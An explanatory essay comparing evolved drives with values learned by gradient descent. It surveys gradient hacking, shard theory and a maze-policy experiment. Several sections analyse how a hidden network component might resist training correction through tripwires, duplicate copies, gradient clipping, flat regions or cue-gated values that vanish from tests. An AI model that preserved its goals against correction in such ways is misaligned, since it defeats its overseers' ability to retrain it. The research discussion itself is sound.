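# Shared weights, gradient descent and the unity of learned values, compared with evolved drives

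## Drives, shared weights and what is being compared

People and other animals have basic drives such as hunger, thirst, fear and attachment, each of which depends partly on its own evolved neural circuits and hormones. An AI system's values are instead stored in the weights of a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes all of these numbers together to lower a single measure of error. Some researchers expect this difference to make AI systems more unified than people, with fewer conflicting parts. Others expect training to produce values that appear only in certain situations. The dispute matters in practice because a model's behaviour in one test is a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere if the same values shape both.

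A hungry and frightened mouse is a simple case of drives in conflict. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, taught mice to associate a tone with electric shocks to the feet, withheld food for 24 hours, and then put each mouse in an unfamiliar place with a food pellet. The tone played when the mouse took its first bite. The mice froze and took longer to return to the pellet than mice for which the tone was not linked to shocks. They also ate less over the seven-minute test, mostly because they ate less in the first two minutes. Both groups had started eating equally quickly before the tone. Hunger can also outweigh fear. Animals of many species put up with pain and threat to get food, particularly when food is scarce, according to *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (2026).

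A developer may want its language model to be both helpful and cautious. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models and treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harmfulness. A question about toxic chemicals might come from a worried parent or from a poisoner, so both aims bear on the answer, and the model may answer fully, answer in part or refuse. This behavior looks a little like the mouse hesitating over its pellet. It is much harder to say whether the internal processes are alike, and asking that question properly takes some vocabulary.

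### The basic terms

A *drive*, such as hunger, is a motivational system tied to one need, with its own sensors, signals and effects on behaviour. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025) describes the general pattern for food, water and sleep: a brain circuit monitors the body's state and prompts behaviour that restores it, more intensely when the deprivation is greater, until the animal has had enough. Drives with their own circuits can still affect one another. When Miralpeix and colleagues silenced a group of neurons known for curbing appetite, the mice returned to their food sooner and also froze less. *Balancing acts* (2026) points out that how the brain arbitrates between needs is far less well understood than the individual circuits.

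A *learned value* is a disposition, acquired through training or experience, to favour some outcomes over others. People have learned values as well as drives. For example, they learn to care about punctuality. Comparing human drives with AI values therefore compares the oldest part of human motivation with something that more closely resembles people's learned values.

The *weights*, or parameters, of a neural network are the adjustable numbers that together determine its output for any given input. *Shared weights* contribute to many behaviours, so changing them for one behaviour can change the others. The *loss* is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and the goal of training is to lower it. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

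An *inner faction* is a part of a mind or network that pushes behaviour towards its own goal, in competition or alliance with other parts. A mind or network can have conflicting aims without having factions. For example, a model that weighs usefulness against danger and gives a partial answer may have none. It would have one if some part of the network pushed for helpfulness regardless of the danger.

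### One step of gradient descent

*Gradient descent* is the method that sets the weights. The network first processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss on its outputs. The program then works backwards through the network's layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. The list of these sensitivities, one per weight, is the gradient, written ∇L. Finally the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with another batch. In symbols:

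θ ← θ − η∇L

θ is the list of all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Suppose a network has only two weights, 0.5 and −0.3, the gradient is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. The new weights are then 0.48 and −0.31, and the loss falls by about 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05. The same rule applies to real networks, which have billions of weights, and each weight gets its own correction in the same step.

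Many training programs add *weight decay*, a steady shrinking of all weights that penalises those that do no work:

θ ← θ − η∇L − ηλθ

λ sets how strongly the weights shrink. The gradient keeps pushing a useful weight back up, so it holds its size, while an idle weight drifts towards zero. The speed of that drift depends heavily on λ and η. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, an idle weight loses a thousandth of its size per step and halves in about 700 steps. With η = 0.00001, a plausible rate for fine-tuning (training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data), halving takes about 700,000 steps.

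### What a step for one behaviour does to another

Let L_A be the loss on one behaviour, say answering questions fully, and L_B the loss on another, say avoiding dangerous detail. Training takes a small step to improve A. What happens to B? For a small enough step, B's loss changes in proportion to its own gradient, so the answer is one line of calculus:

change in L_B ≈ −η ∇L_A·∇L_B

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula for networks that learn several tasks at once, and *GRACE* (2026) uses it to choose data for training language models to reason. The approximation leaves out terms that shrink faster than the step does.

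Keep ∇L_A = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. If the gradient for B is (1, 2), the inner product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and B's loss falls by 0.04 although nobody was training B. Two other gradients for B give quite different results:

| Gradient for B | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in B's loss | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | −0.04 | help |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.03 | conflict |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | independence |

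In the last row both behaviours depend on both weights, and the effects happen to cancel. Independence is more reliable when the behaviours use separate weights. If A used only the first weight and B only the second, their gradients would look like (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the inner product would be zero whatever the numbers. Shi and colleagues use this in a method that finds the layers of a network where tasks conflict most often, gives each task its own copy of those layers, and retrains. A step for one task then cannot change another task's copy.

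The sign of the inner product shows whether two gradients help or conflict with each other, but its size depends on how long they are. Researchers therefore often report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 (directly opposed) to 1 (the same direction). The cosines in the table are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, but measured cosines can be much closer to 0. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with the gradient of a set of safety examples. The cosine was 0.02 on clean data, close to independence. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the user's data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. In a space with millions of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost exactly at right angles, so even −0.16 is far from what chance would produce.

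Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, also read positive, negative and near-zero cosines as synergy, conflict and independence. But in their experiments on predicting molecular properties, the cosines tracked the real relations between tasks only when the tasks shared enough examples. Below about 30% overlap, the signal was indistinguishable from noise. A user's data and a set of safety examples may not overlap at all, so a cosine between them is weak evidence about whether the two aims are opposed in general. By calculus, it still gives the immediate effect of the next small step.

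The formula also applies only to one moment in training. Gradients change as the weights change, so two behaviours that conflict at one point may help each other later. A negative inner product means that the same adjustment would improve one behaviour and damage another, which can happen even in a network where no part has a goal of its own.

### How evolution differs

Natural selection works on whole organisms. A mutation alters how an animal develops, which can affect how many offspring it leaves, and over generations the mutation becomes more or less common. Nothing in this process computes how much each connection in the brain contributed to the result. Inefficient or conflicting circuits can therefore persist as long as the animals that have them reproduce well enough.

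Selection shapes an animal's genes rather than adjusting its brain during its life. The genes build circuits that issue rewards and punishments, and the animal learns from those. An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out a theory of this arrangement by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out rather like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which determines what the learning subsystem comes to want. The steering subsystem rewards food, warmth, play and company rather than survival and reproduction themselves, because a signal based on those would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its centre for learning associations. The theory's details are far from validated, as the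 essay acknowledges, but the broad point that reward circuits change little within a life does not depend on them.

This complicates the usual comparison between evolution and gradient descent. If Byrnes is roughly right, training a network is most like an animal's learning within its lifetime, and evolution is more like the engineers who choose the loss. The loss also differs from a hunger circuit, which stays in the animal and keeps producing hunger, because the loss is part of the training program and the model keeps only the dispositions it produced once training stops.

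### Two claims in one contrast

The contrast between evolved drives and trained networks combines two independent claims. The first is that drives have partly separate circuits, whereas learned values share weights. The second is that an animal learns from many rewards, whereas a network learns from one loss. It is easy to build a system that has shared weights or a single loss but not both. The networks of Shi and colleagues have shared layers and a separate loss for each task. An engineer could also train two networks with no weights in common on a single loss, the sum of their individual losses.

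The weights of real models are shared, but unevenly. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models, networks that score answers as a human judge would and whose scores then guide the training of a language model. They trained some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. Nearly half of the neurons tied to either aim were tied to both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpful model and activity from a harmless model pushed its scores in opposite directions. The models were small and score text without writing any, so the proportion of shared neurons may well differ in a large assistant.

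Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, studied attention heads, the components that draw information from other parts of the text, in larger language models. They ranked the heads by how strongly safety training opposed general ability in them and by how much general ability relied on them. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, safety training confined to the worst-ranked quarter of heads cut the average score on general tests from 76.9 to 54.8. The same training on the best-ranked quarter cut it only to 73.3, and the model came out slightly safer. So even within one set of weights, some weights can matter more to a given value than others do. Still, Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects.

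On signals, "one loss" may be less of a contrast with evolved drives than it sounds, because a single number can combine several aims. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used for safety-related requests in training GPT-5. An answer is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and the reward is their product, r = h·s. (Training raises a reward and lowers a loss, so the two differ only by a minus sign.) A fully unsafe answer gets 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.6. The model can therefore do well on both scores, and its reward is higher when it does.

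Adding two losses together does not guarantee such a result. In the conflict case from the table, training on L_A + L_B gives a combined gradient of (0, 2). One step lowers each loss by 0.02, which is less than half the drop in A's loss from a step on L_A alone. If B's gradient is doubled to (−4, 2), the combined step lowers B's loss by 0.14 but raises A's by 0.01, even though the total falls.

Three views draw different conclusions from these facts. One holds that training on a single loss removes competing goals within the network, because gradient descent corrects any part that pursues its own goal in a way that increases the loss. Another, developed in shard theory, holds that training leaves context-bound values, which steer behaviour only when certain cues are present and can survive later training that never presents those cues. The third attributes inner conflict to limited computation.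 On this view, any mind that cannot consider everything at once, whether built by evolution or gradient descent, will find the same prospect attractive or repellent depending on which aspects it is considering.

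## The view that one loss dissolves inner factions

In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay for the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge explained in detail why gradient descent might prevent a model from having rival parts.

The essay is about *gradient hackers*, hypothetical parts of a network that influence its outputs so that training moves the weights towards their own goals instead of a lower loss. Millidge argues that such parts probably could not form under an idealised version of gradient descent, or could not last long if they did. The argument covers training on examples whose selection the model does not influence, as when it learns to predict existing text.

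### Five properties of gradient descent

Gradient descent corrects every weight in the same step, so a harmful part of the network has no protection. Suppose a part adds u × v to the output, where u is a weight inside the part and v is the weight on its connection to the rest of the network. The right contribution is zero, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(uv)². With u = v = 1, the gradient is 1 for each weight. One step with a learning rate of η = 0.1 reduces both weights to 0.9, and the contribution falls from 1 to 0.81. In a real network, the same step also changes the weights that supply the part's inputs and all those between the part and the final output. A part could escape correction by having no effect on the loss, but Leo Gao, an AI researcher, points out in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* that multiplying a part's output by zero would protect it perfectly and also make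 it useless.

Gradient descent also steps in the steepest downhill direction, changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. It therefore corrects a harmful part even when other parts are useful, whereas a method that accepted any improvement could leave the harmful part alone as long as something else in the network improved enough to make up for it. If a part lowers the loss along one route through the network and raises it along another, the gradient adds up the corrections for both.

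Gradient descent also does not track what each part of a network has contributed over time. The gradient depends on the current weights and examples, so a part gains no protection from having been useful a thousand steps ago, or from being about to become useful. Parts therefore cannot trade help now for protection later. Many training programs do keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, but it only smooths the steps and does not record each part's contribution.

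The last two properties rule out threats. Gradient descent uses only the first-order effect of each weight on the loss, with the others held fixed, and measures it only at the network's current weights. A tripwire might make the network fail badly if training alters a certain part. If the failure occurs only at weights some distance away, or only when several weights change together, it doesn't affect the gradient. Training sets off the tripwire, the loss jumps, and the following steps dismantle the tripwire along with everything else that contributed to the failure.

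Millidge formed this view after trying and failing to build toy gradient hackers by hand, though he acknowledges that the failure could reflect a lack of creativity. Gao and several others had made a similar attempt and found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

### A network that fails if its goal changes

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed such a threat in *Gradient hacking*. A model with a goal of its own might check whether the goal still met some criterion and fail badly if it did not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so Hubinger reasoned that gradient descent would leave the goal alone and the model would never have to fail.

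*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* answers with elementary calculus. On a smooth loss, if raising a weight very slightly makes the loss worse, lowering it very slightly makes the loss better by the same amount, so the loss cannot slope upward in both directions. A network might still fail after a larger change, but the gradient would not reflect that. By November 2022 Hubinger no longer endorsed the example.

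In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers how training would act on a check that makes a model fail if its goal changes. If the model fails only beyond a sharp threshold, training pushes the goal past the threshold, and the goal then bounces back and forth across it. Making failure more likely as the goal changes has much the same effect, because training responds to actual failures, not to their probability. If performance instead worsens gradually, the goal can stay roughly where the penalty for changing it balances the benefit. But the model is then always failing slightly, so training constantly pushes to weaken the check. Ngo adds that weakening it might be hard if the model were intelligent and determined.

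Hubinger replied that he was mostly worried about models that already perform almost perfectly. In such models, the loss would put no pressure on the goal, and a gradual penalty would only have to counter random drift. Ngo doubted that this case matters much, because real tasks are too complex for a perfect score and developers can always set harder ones.

Couldn't a network protect its goal by keeping a spare copy? Gao's *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* imagines two identical modules and a component that ruins the output whenever they disagree. To put numbers on this, let p and q be the two copies, both equal to 3, and suppose that the task would go better if their average were 1:

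L = ½((p + q)/2 − 1)² + 1000(p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for disagreement. While the copies agree, its gradient is zero, and the first term gives p and q the same gradient, 1. A step with η = 0.1 moves both to 2.9. They still agree, so the penalty never applies, and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.8.

Gao also proves that no smooth way of combining the copies would help. Both copies are protected only if the output does not respond to a small change in either one while they agree. But then it also does not respond when both change together, so it is the same whatever value they agree on, and the goal stored in them has no effect.

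There is also a little experimental evidence. A commenter on Hubinger's post recalled training a small network to misread one handwritten digit as another while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. The commenter hoped the error would survive further training on correct labels, but that training fixed it. The commenter had not tried very hard to make the error last.

### Why genetic algorithms might allow factions

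A *genetic algorithm* makes random changes to a network and keeps the versions that do better. In the example of the two copies, suppose a mutation changes p to 2.9 and leaves q at 3. The penalty is 10, the total loss rises from 2 to about 11.9, and the algorithm discards the mutant. A mutation would survive only if it changed both copies almost identically, which is very unlikely. The copies therefore protect each other from mutation, but not from gradient descent.

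Millidge groups genetic algorithms with other methods that find a direction in which the loss falls, but not the steepest one. These methods leave slack, so one subnetwork can hurt performance while another makes up for it. He thinks they are closer to biological life than gradient descent is, and that gradient hackers would show up much more clearly if engineers trained networks with them. This would explain why an evolved brain can contain parts that work against each other while a network trained by gradient descent does not.

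The contrast between evolution and gradient descent is less sharp than it looks. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) analysed a simple algorithm in which a parent produces several offspring, each with small random changes to every weight, and the best of the family becomes the next parent. When the changes are small enough, the average path follows the gradient, with noise that pushes the weights sideways. In a network with 241 weights, the loss averaged over 480 runs matched that of gradient descent until the slope became too gentle for the size of the mutations.

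Whitelam's condition requires the slope to be much larger than the mutation size times the sharpest curvature. For the two copies, the slope is about 1.4 and the sharpest curvature is 4,000, so mutations would have to be much smaller than 0.00035. With mutations that small, even a genetic algorithm would on average move both copies together. With larger ones, the protection Gao describes works. The difference between the two methods therefore depends partly on mutation size. Neither analysis applies directly to animals, whose mutations change genes and affect the connections in a brain only indirectly.

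### Opposition that costs nothing

Most inner conflict would not involve a part that steers training. For example, one part of a model might push for full answers while another pushes for caution. Millidge's argument extends easily to such conflicts if they make the outputs worse, because the same corrections apply. But two parts can also oppose each other without making the outputs worse.

Suppose a network's output is (a − b)x, so that one part raises it with strength a and another lowers it with strength b. The input x and the target are both 1. With a = 5 and b = 4, the output equals the target, so the gradient of the loss ½(a − b − 1)² is zero for both weights and training leaves the two parts opposed. A network with a = 1 and b = 0 has the same output and the same loss without any opposition.

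Correcting an error does not end the opposition between a and b either. If both start at 5, the output is 0, which is too low. Gradient descent raises a and lowers b by equal amounts until they reach 5.5 and 4.5, so their sum stays at 10.

The sum stays fixed because raising a and b together doesn't change the loss. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Neural Mechanics*. The weights of many common network components can be changed in some way without affecting the loss, and each such symmetry keeps a certain combination of weights constant when gradient descent takes extremely small steps. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) studies these combinations in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With weight decay, they no longer stay constant. Large steps change some of them and leave others fixed, according to *Symmetry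 Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026). Large steps would not help in the stand-off, because the corrections to a and b cancel at any step size.

Weight decay helps remove opposition that causes no error in the output, which the loss alone leaves in place. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the sum a + b shrinks by a thousandth per step and falls from 9 to below 0.1 in about 4,500 steps. The pair approaches a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where both parts push the output up. An error in the output halves in about three steps, but a + b takes about 700 to halve, and far longer at the small learning rates of fine-tuning.

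*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) reports the same difference in speed in a much more general setting. For models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, Kim proved that, within certain limits on step size and weight decay, changes to the weights that affect any training prediction settle faster than changes that affect none. Only weight decay acts on the slower kind. Kim uses this to explain *grokking*, in which a network gets much better on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In an experiment on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), the delay varied with the learning rate and weight decay almost exactly as predicted. The theory does not explain grokking that occurs without weight decay, or cover the adaptive optimisers that developers commonly use for language models.

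Kim also distinguishes weight changes that affect no predictions from those that affect them only outside the training data. A stand-off can be of the second kind. Suppose a responds to one cue and b to another, and the two cues always appear together in training. The output in training is then always 5 − 4 = 1, but a new input with only the first cue gives 5, and one with only the second gives −4. After weight decay, either cue alone gives about 0.5.

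### Broad values and narrow ones

Training might also unify values by favouring simplicity, since a single broad value may serve the same function as several narrow ones and be simpler to represent.

Weight decay provides such a pressure. Suppose the right output is 1 in each of four situations. The network could use four separate weights of 1, or one shared weight of 1 that acts in all four. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. The penalty is smallest when the shared weight is 0.8 and each separate weight is 0.2, which gives a sum of 0.8. The shared weight then produces most of each output, but a fifth still comes from a separate weight.

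Ngo's *Value systematization* applies the idea to values. He uses the term for the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may come to care about total welfare and then treat honesty as a means to it. An AI system that valued both obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. One that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value power. More unified values are not necessarily better, and Ngo regards this process as the most plausible route to AI systems with dangerous large-scale goals.

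Simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Gradient descent contributes to conservatism because it changes a network's representations only a little at a time. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited than brains in size and data and have less need to simplify. If he is right, the argument from simplicity gives some reason to expect AI systems to be *less* unified than people.

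Simplicity can also make values narrower. Ngo imagines a model that values acquiring resources and is then fine-tuned with money as the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if that were simpler to represent, the broader value might disappear. It is also unclear how much a broad value simplifies the network as a whole, since pursuing it may take more complicated plans.

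A commenter on the essay objected that the evidence for systematization comes from people doing moral philosophy, which has little in common with gradient descent. An agent that cares about three things has no obvious reason to replace them with a fourth that summarises them. Ngo answered that conflicts between separate values often have no clear resolution, and a broader value provides one. The commenter pointed out that people with conflicting values still choose, usually by following whichever value matters more to them at the time. The objection seems strong against the idea that a mind would choose to unify its values, but it does not apply to the arithmetic of weight decay. Ngo calls the idea speculative. Experiments that compare broad with narrow solutions are a better guide to the strength of the effect than analogies with moral philosophy.

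### Where real training departs from the ideal

Millidge lists several features of real training that might protect a gradient hacker. One is *gradient clipping*, which caps the size of the gradient to keep training numerically stable. If the cap is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.01 in a step, however much it increases the loss. A weight of 10,000 would take at least a million steps to reach zero.

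Because gradients are averaged over a batch, corrections to a part can also cancel if it raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others. This matters even without a gradient hacker. Training on L_A + L_B settles where the two gradients add up to zero, but the two aims may still pull the weights in opposite directions with equal strength. A single loss can therefore produce a compromise between aims while the conflict remains in the training data.

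Gradient descent also makes slow progress where the loss is very flat or curves very unevenly. Millidge thinks a gradient hacker could survive a whole training run in an extremely flat region, though better optimisers would remove it sooner. *Tessellating Hills* shows how uneven ground can cause a different problem. The experiment ran gradient descent with a little noise on an artificial landscape that sloped steadily in one main direction and had small repeating hills in sixteen others. Each pattern of hills grew as the path moved in that pattern's own direction, so a pattern that deflected the path that way strengthened itself. After about 2,500 steps one combination of patterns took over, and by about step 4,000 progress had stopped. The author calls the model contrived and says it reveals little about how common such patterns are in real networks. One commenter suspected that the path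 had merely caught on the first suitable ridge, with no competition between patterns.

Some networks also contain operations that no gradient can pass through. A staircase function, for example, is flat almost everywhere, so it can transmit information while blocking corrections to the computation that comes before it. Gao was unsure that a network could learn a stable staircase, but noted that something similar already happens when a language model in reinforcement learning produces discrete words and then reads them back.

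Engineers could look for most of these weak points without understanding the network in detail. They know where the gradients stop, and they can check whether clipping keeps affecting the same weights. Millidge thinks only a part that exploited cancellation within batches would be hard to detect.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger exception, because the model's own actions help determine what it learns from next. Millidge explicitly leaves it out of his argument, since a part of the model could then strengthen itself by steering the model towards experiences that reward that part.

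## The view that context-bound values survive training

Shard theory starts from reinforcement learning, the case that Millidge left out. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published it in 2022 as an account of how people come to have values. David Udell, who worked on the same research programme, presented it as a theory of any neural network, human or artificial, that learns from reward.

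Pope and Turner use "value" to mean any context-dependent influence on decisions, from a taste for doughnuts to a commitment to honesty.

### How rewards become values

Pope and Turner's main example is a hungry baby who happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice. A hardwired circuit responds to the sugar with a reward, which strengthens whatever computations in the baby's brain led to the sip and makes them more likely to run in similar circumstances. At first the result is little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch she sees in front of her. Later, when she has some grasp of where things are, she happens to turn around, sees a pouch, and drinks. This time the reward also strengthens turning around when she believes there is juice behind her.

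After many such rewards, the baby has a collection of habits and simple plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this collection a *shard*, which they define as the computations that become active in certain contexts and grew out of similar past rewards. They use "context" to mean the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain, so either seeing juice or thinking about it can activate the shard.

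Several shards can be active at once. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that end in juice, while another shard, which grew out of adults' smiles, makes her more likely to turn to her father. Pope and Turner call this bidding. A baby who keeps turning back and forth gets neither juice nor smiles, so she learns to settle on one plan.

The juice shard steers behavior toward juice rather than reward because the reward strengthened thoughts of juice, among other computations. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would refuse a brain wire that directly stimulated their reward circuits. Someone who likes juice can foresee that they would drink less of it with the wire.

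The theory also offers explanations for some familiar inconsistencies. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest this is because most of the rewards people get for helping children come from helping them in person. Some shoppers stay out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation, which would be pointless for an agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes. It makes sense if seeing sweets activates one of the shopper's shards and the others steer the shopper away from situations that activate it.

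These explanations are plausible, but Pope and Turner already knew about the behaviour they were explaining. They do say that the theory rules out people becoming timid near tall sunflowers, because no history of rewards would have made them so. But hardly any theory of human motivation predicts such timidity, so this is a very easy test to pass.

Shards compete to influence behaviour, but Pope and Turner compare most of them to a thermostat or a bacterium, not to small agents with their own models of the world. Udell expects larger shards to become able to plan around each other and even negotiate, which is much closer to a mind with inner factions.

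### Why shared weights matter less on this view

Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, assume that the human cortex starts out much like an untrained network. They argue that the genome cannot hardwire a love of apple juice or a fear of death because it cannot encode where in the brain those concepts will form. It can only supply crude rewards for things like sugar and perhaps smiling faces.

If this is right, people's values are part of a large learned network that also handles perception and planning. Udell compares the cortex to an artificial network and the hardwired reward circuits beneath it to the training signal that developers choose. People and AI systems would then both store their values in shared weights. Since people have context-bound values, shared weights would not be enough to prevent them.

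Udell also treats sharing between shards as a matter of degree. Two shards that recognise objects with the same circuits have a common picture of the world. A shard with its own recognition circuits may have a picture that guides behaviour only while that shard is active.

Some animal behaviour fits this account badly. Salt-starved rats are drawn to cues they associate with extremely salty water, and hormonal changes during pregnancy lead first-time mothers to groom and care for their young without practice. Hardwired machinery explains both more easily than a history of rewards does. The comparison between brains and artificial networks therefore works better for people's learned values than for their drives.

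### How a value can outlast training

The theory's claim about survival can be put in a very small model. Suppose that two learned values contribute to a network's output:

y = g₁(x)v₁ + g₂(x)v₂

Here x is the input, and v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the two values. The gates g₁ and g₂ run from 0 to 1 and depend on which cues are present in x. If the right output is t and the loss is ½(y − t)², the gradient for v₂ is:

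∂L/∂v₂ = (y − t) × g₂(x)

If the cue for the second value never appears during fine-tuning, g₂ is always zero and so is this gradient, however large the error. Fine-tuning corrects only v₁. When the cue returns after training, v₂ influences the output as strongly as before. Millidge's argument that gradient descent corrects any part that raises the loss does not apply, because v₂ has no effect on the loss while g₂ is zero.

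Weight decay still shrinks v₂. If it removes one part in 100,000 per step, about 90% of v₂ remains after 10,000 steps (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and halving it would take about 69,000 steps. A short fine-tuning run therefore leaves the value almost intact, but a long enough run would shrink it to almost nothing.

Gates may also leak. Suppose that g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 0.05 throughout fine-tuning, so that v₂ receives one twentieth of the gradient it would get with its gate fully open. If v₁ and v₂ both start at 1 and the right output is 1, the leak from v₂ makes the output too high, at 1.05. Gradient descent lowers both values to correct this, but it lowers v₁ twenty times as fast. By the time the error has gone, v₁ has fallen to about 0.95 and v₂ only to about 0.9975.

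If other examples hold v₁ at 1, the second value shrinks further, but slowly. The leak reduces the error to a twentieth, then reduces the gradient that reaches v₂ by the same factor, so each correction is 1/400 of what it would be with the gate open. With a learning rate of 0.1, v₂ takes about 2,800 steps to halve, compared with seven if the gate were open.

A few examples that contain the cue make a large difference. Suppose one example in a thousand opens the second gate fully and closes the first, and the right output for it is zero. At the same learning rate, each such example removes a tenth of v₂, so v₂ halves after seven of them, or about 7,000 steps. A value therefore lasts much longer if its cue is absent from later training than if it is rare.

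### What the small model leaves out

The most important omission is that real values share many of their weights, whereas v₁ and v₂ are separate weights. To include some sharing, let v₁ = w × u₁ and v₂ = w × u₂, with all three new weights starting at 1. If we close the second gate and fine-tune the network until the first value's output falls from 1 to 0.5, training lowers w and u₁ together until each is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But v₂ also depends on w, so it falls to about 0.71 even though its gate was closed throughout.

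If the target had been 2 instead of 0.5, v₂ would have risen to 1.41. When weights are shared, training on something else can therefore change a value, strengthening it as easily as weakening it.

The optimiser matters too. Adaptive optimisers divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. In the leaking example, v₁ and v₂ would both end up near 0.95, and the nearly closed gate would no longer protect the second value. A completely closed gate would still protect it from the loss, because its gradient would be zero and would stay zero after the division.

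Finally, real networks learn their gates, so fine-tuning might make g₂ close in more situations without changing v₂. The behaviour would then disappear from ordinary tests but return with some unusual cue. The small model shows that a value can survive this way, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

### Cheese or the corner

In an early test of shard theory, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese was almost the same as going to the corner.

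The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Turner, who supervised the project, expected the choice to depend on how much a maze resembled the mazes where the network had earned rewards.

The team tried to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. They used three distances: the straight line from the corner to the cheese, the straight line from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

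Even among mazes with equally long routes to the cheese, the network went to the cheese more often when it was closer to the splitting point in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese close by activates the goal of reaching it. The results were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks trained with cheese in larger or smaller regions.

The team also looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the eleven with copies from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40% of mazes. It changed in only 11% when the copies came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly information about the cheese and a little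 about the rest of the maze.

Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. Control was partial, since the network was easier to steer to places near its usual path to the top right than to distant ones, and changing all eleven channels worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also have had ways of finding cheese that the team had not identified.

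The researchers could adjust the two goals separately. They recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. They built a second vector for the top-right corner in a similar way, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. When they made both changes at once, they were surprised to get both effects without interference.

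This is good evidence that one training signal can produce behaviour that serves different goals in different contexts, but weaker evidence that the network stores two separate values. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may have changed what the network perceived and not its attraction to cheese. The vectors also could not both strengthen and weaken each attraction, since adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking and subtracting the corner vector did not make the corner less attractive.

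The experiment also did not test whether both goals would survive further training. The network never had to choose between cheese and corner during training, so a tendency to seek the corner reduced its reward very little. Testing survival would mean training the network further on mazes that rewarded only one goal, then checking whether the other still appeared in the contexts that used to activate it. Researchers have since run tests of this general kind on language models.

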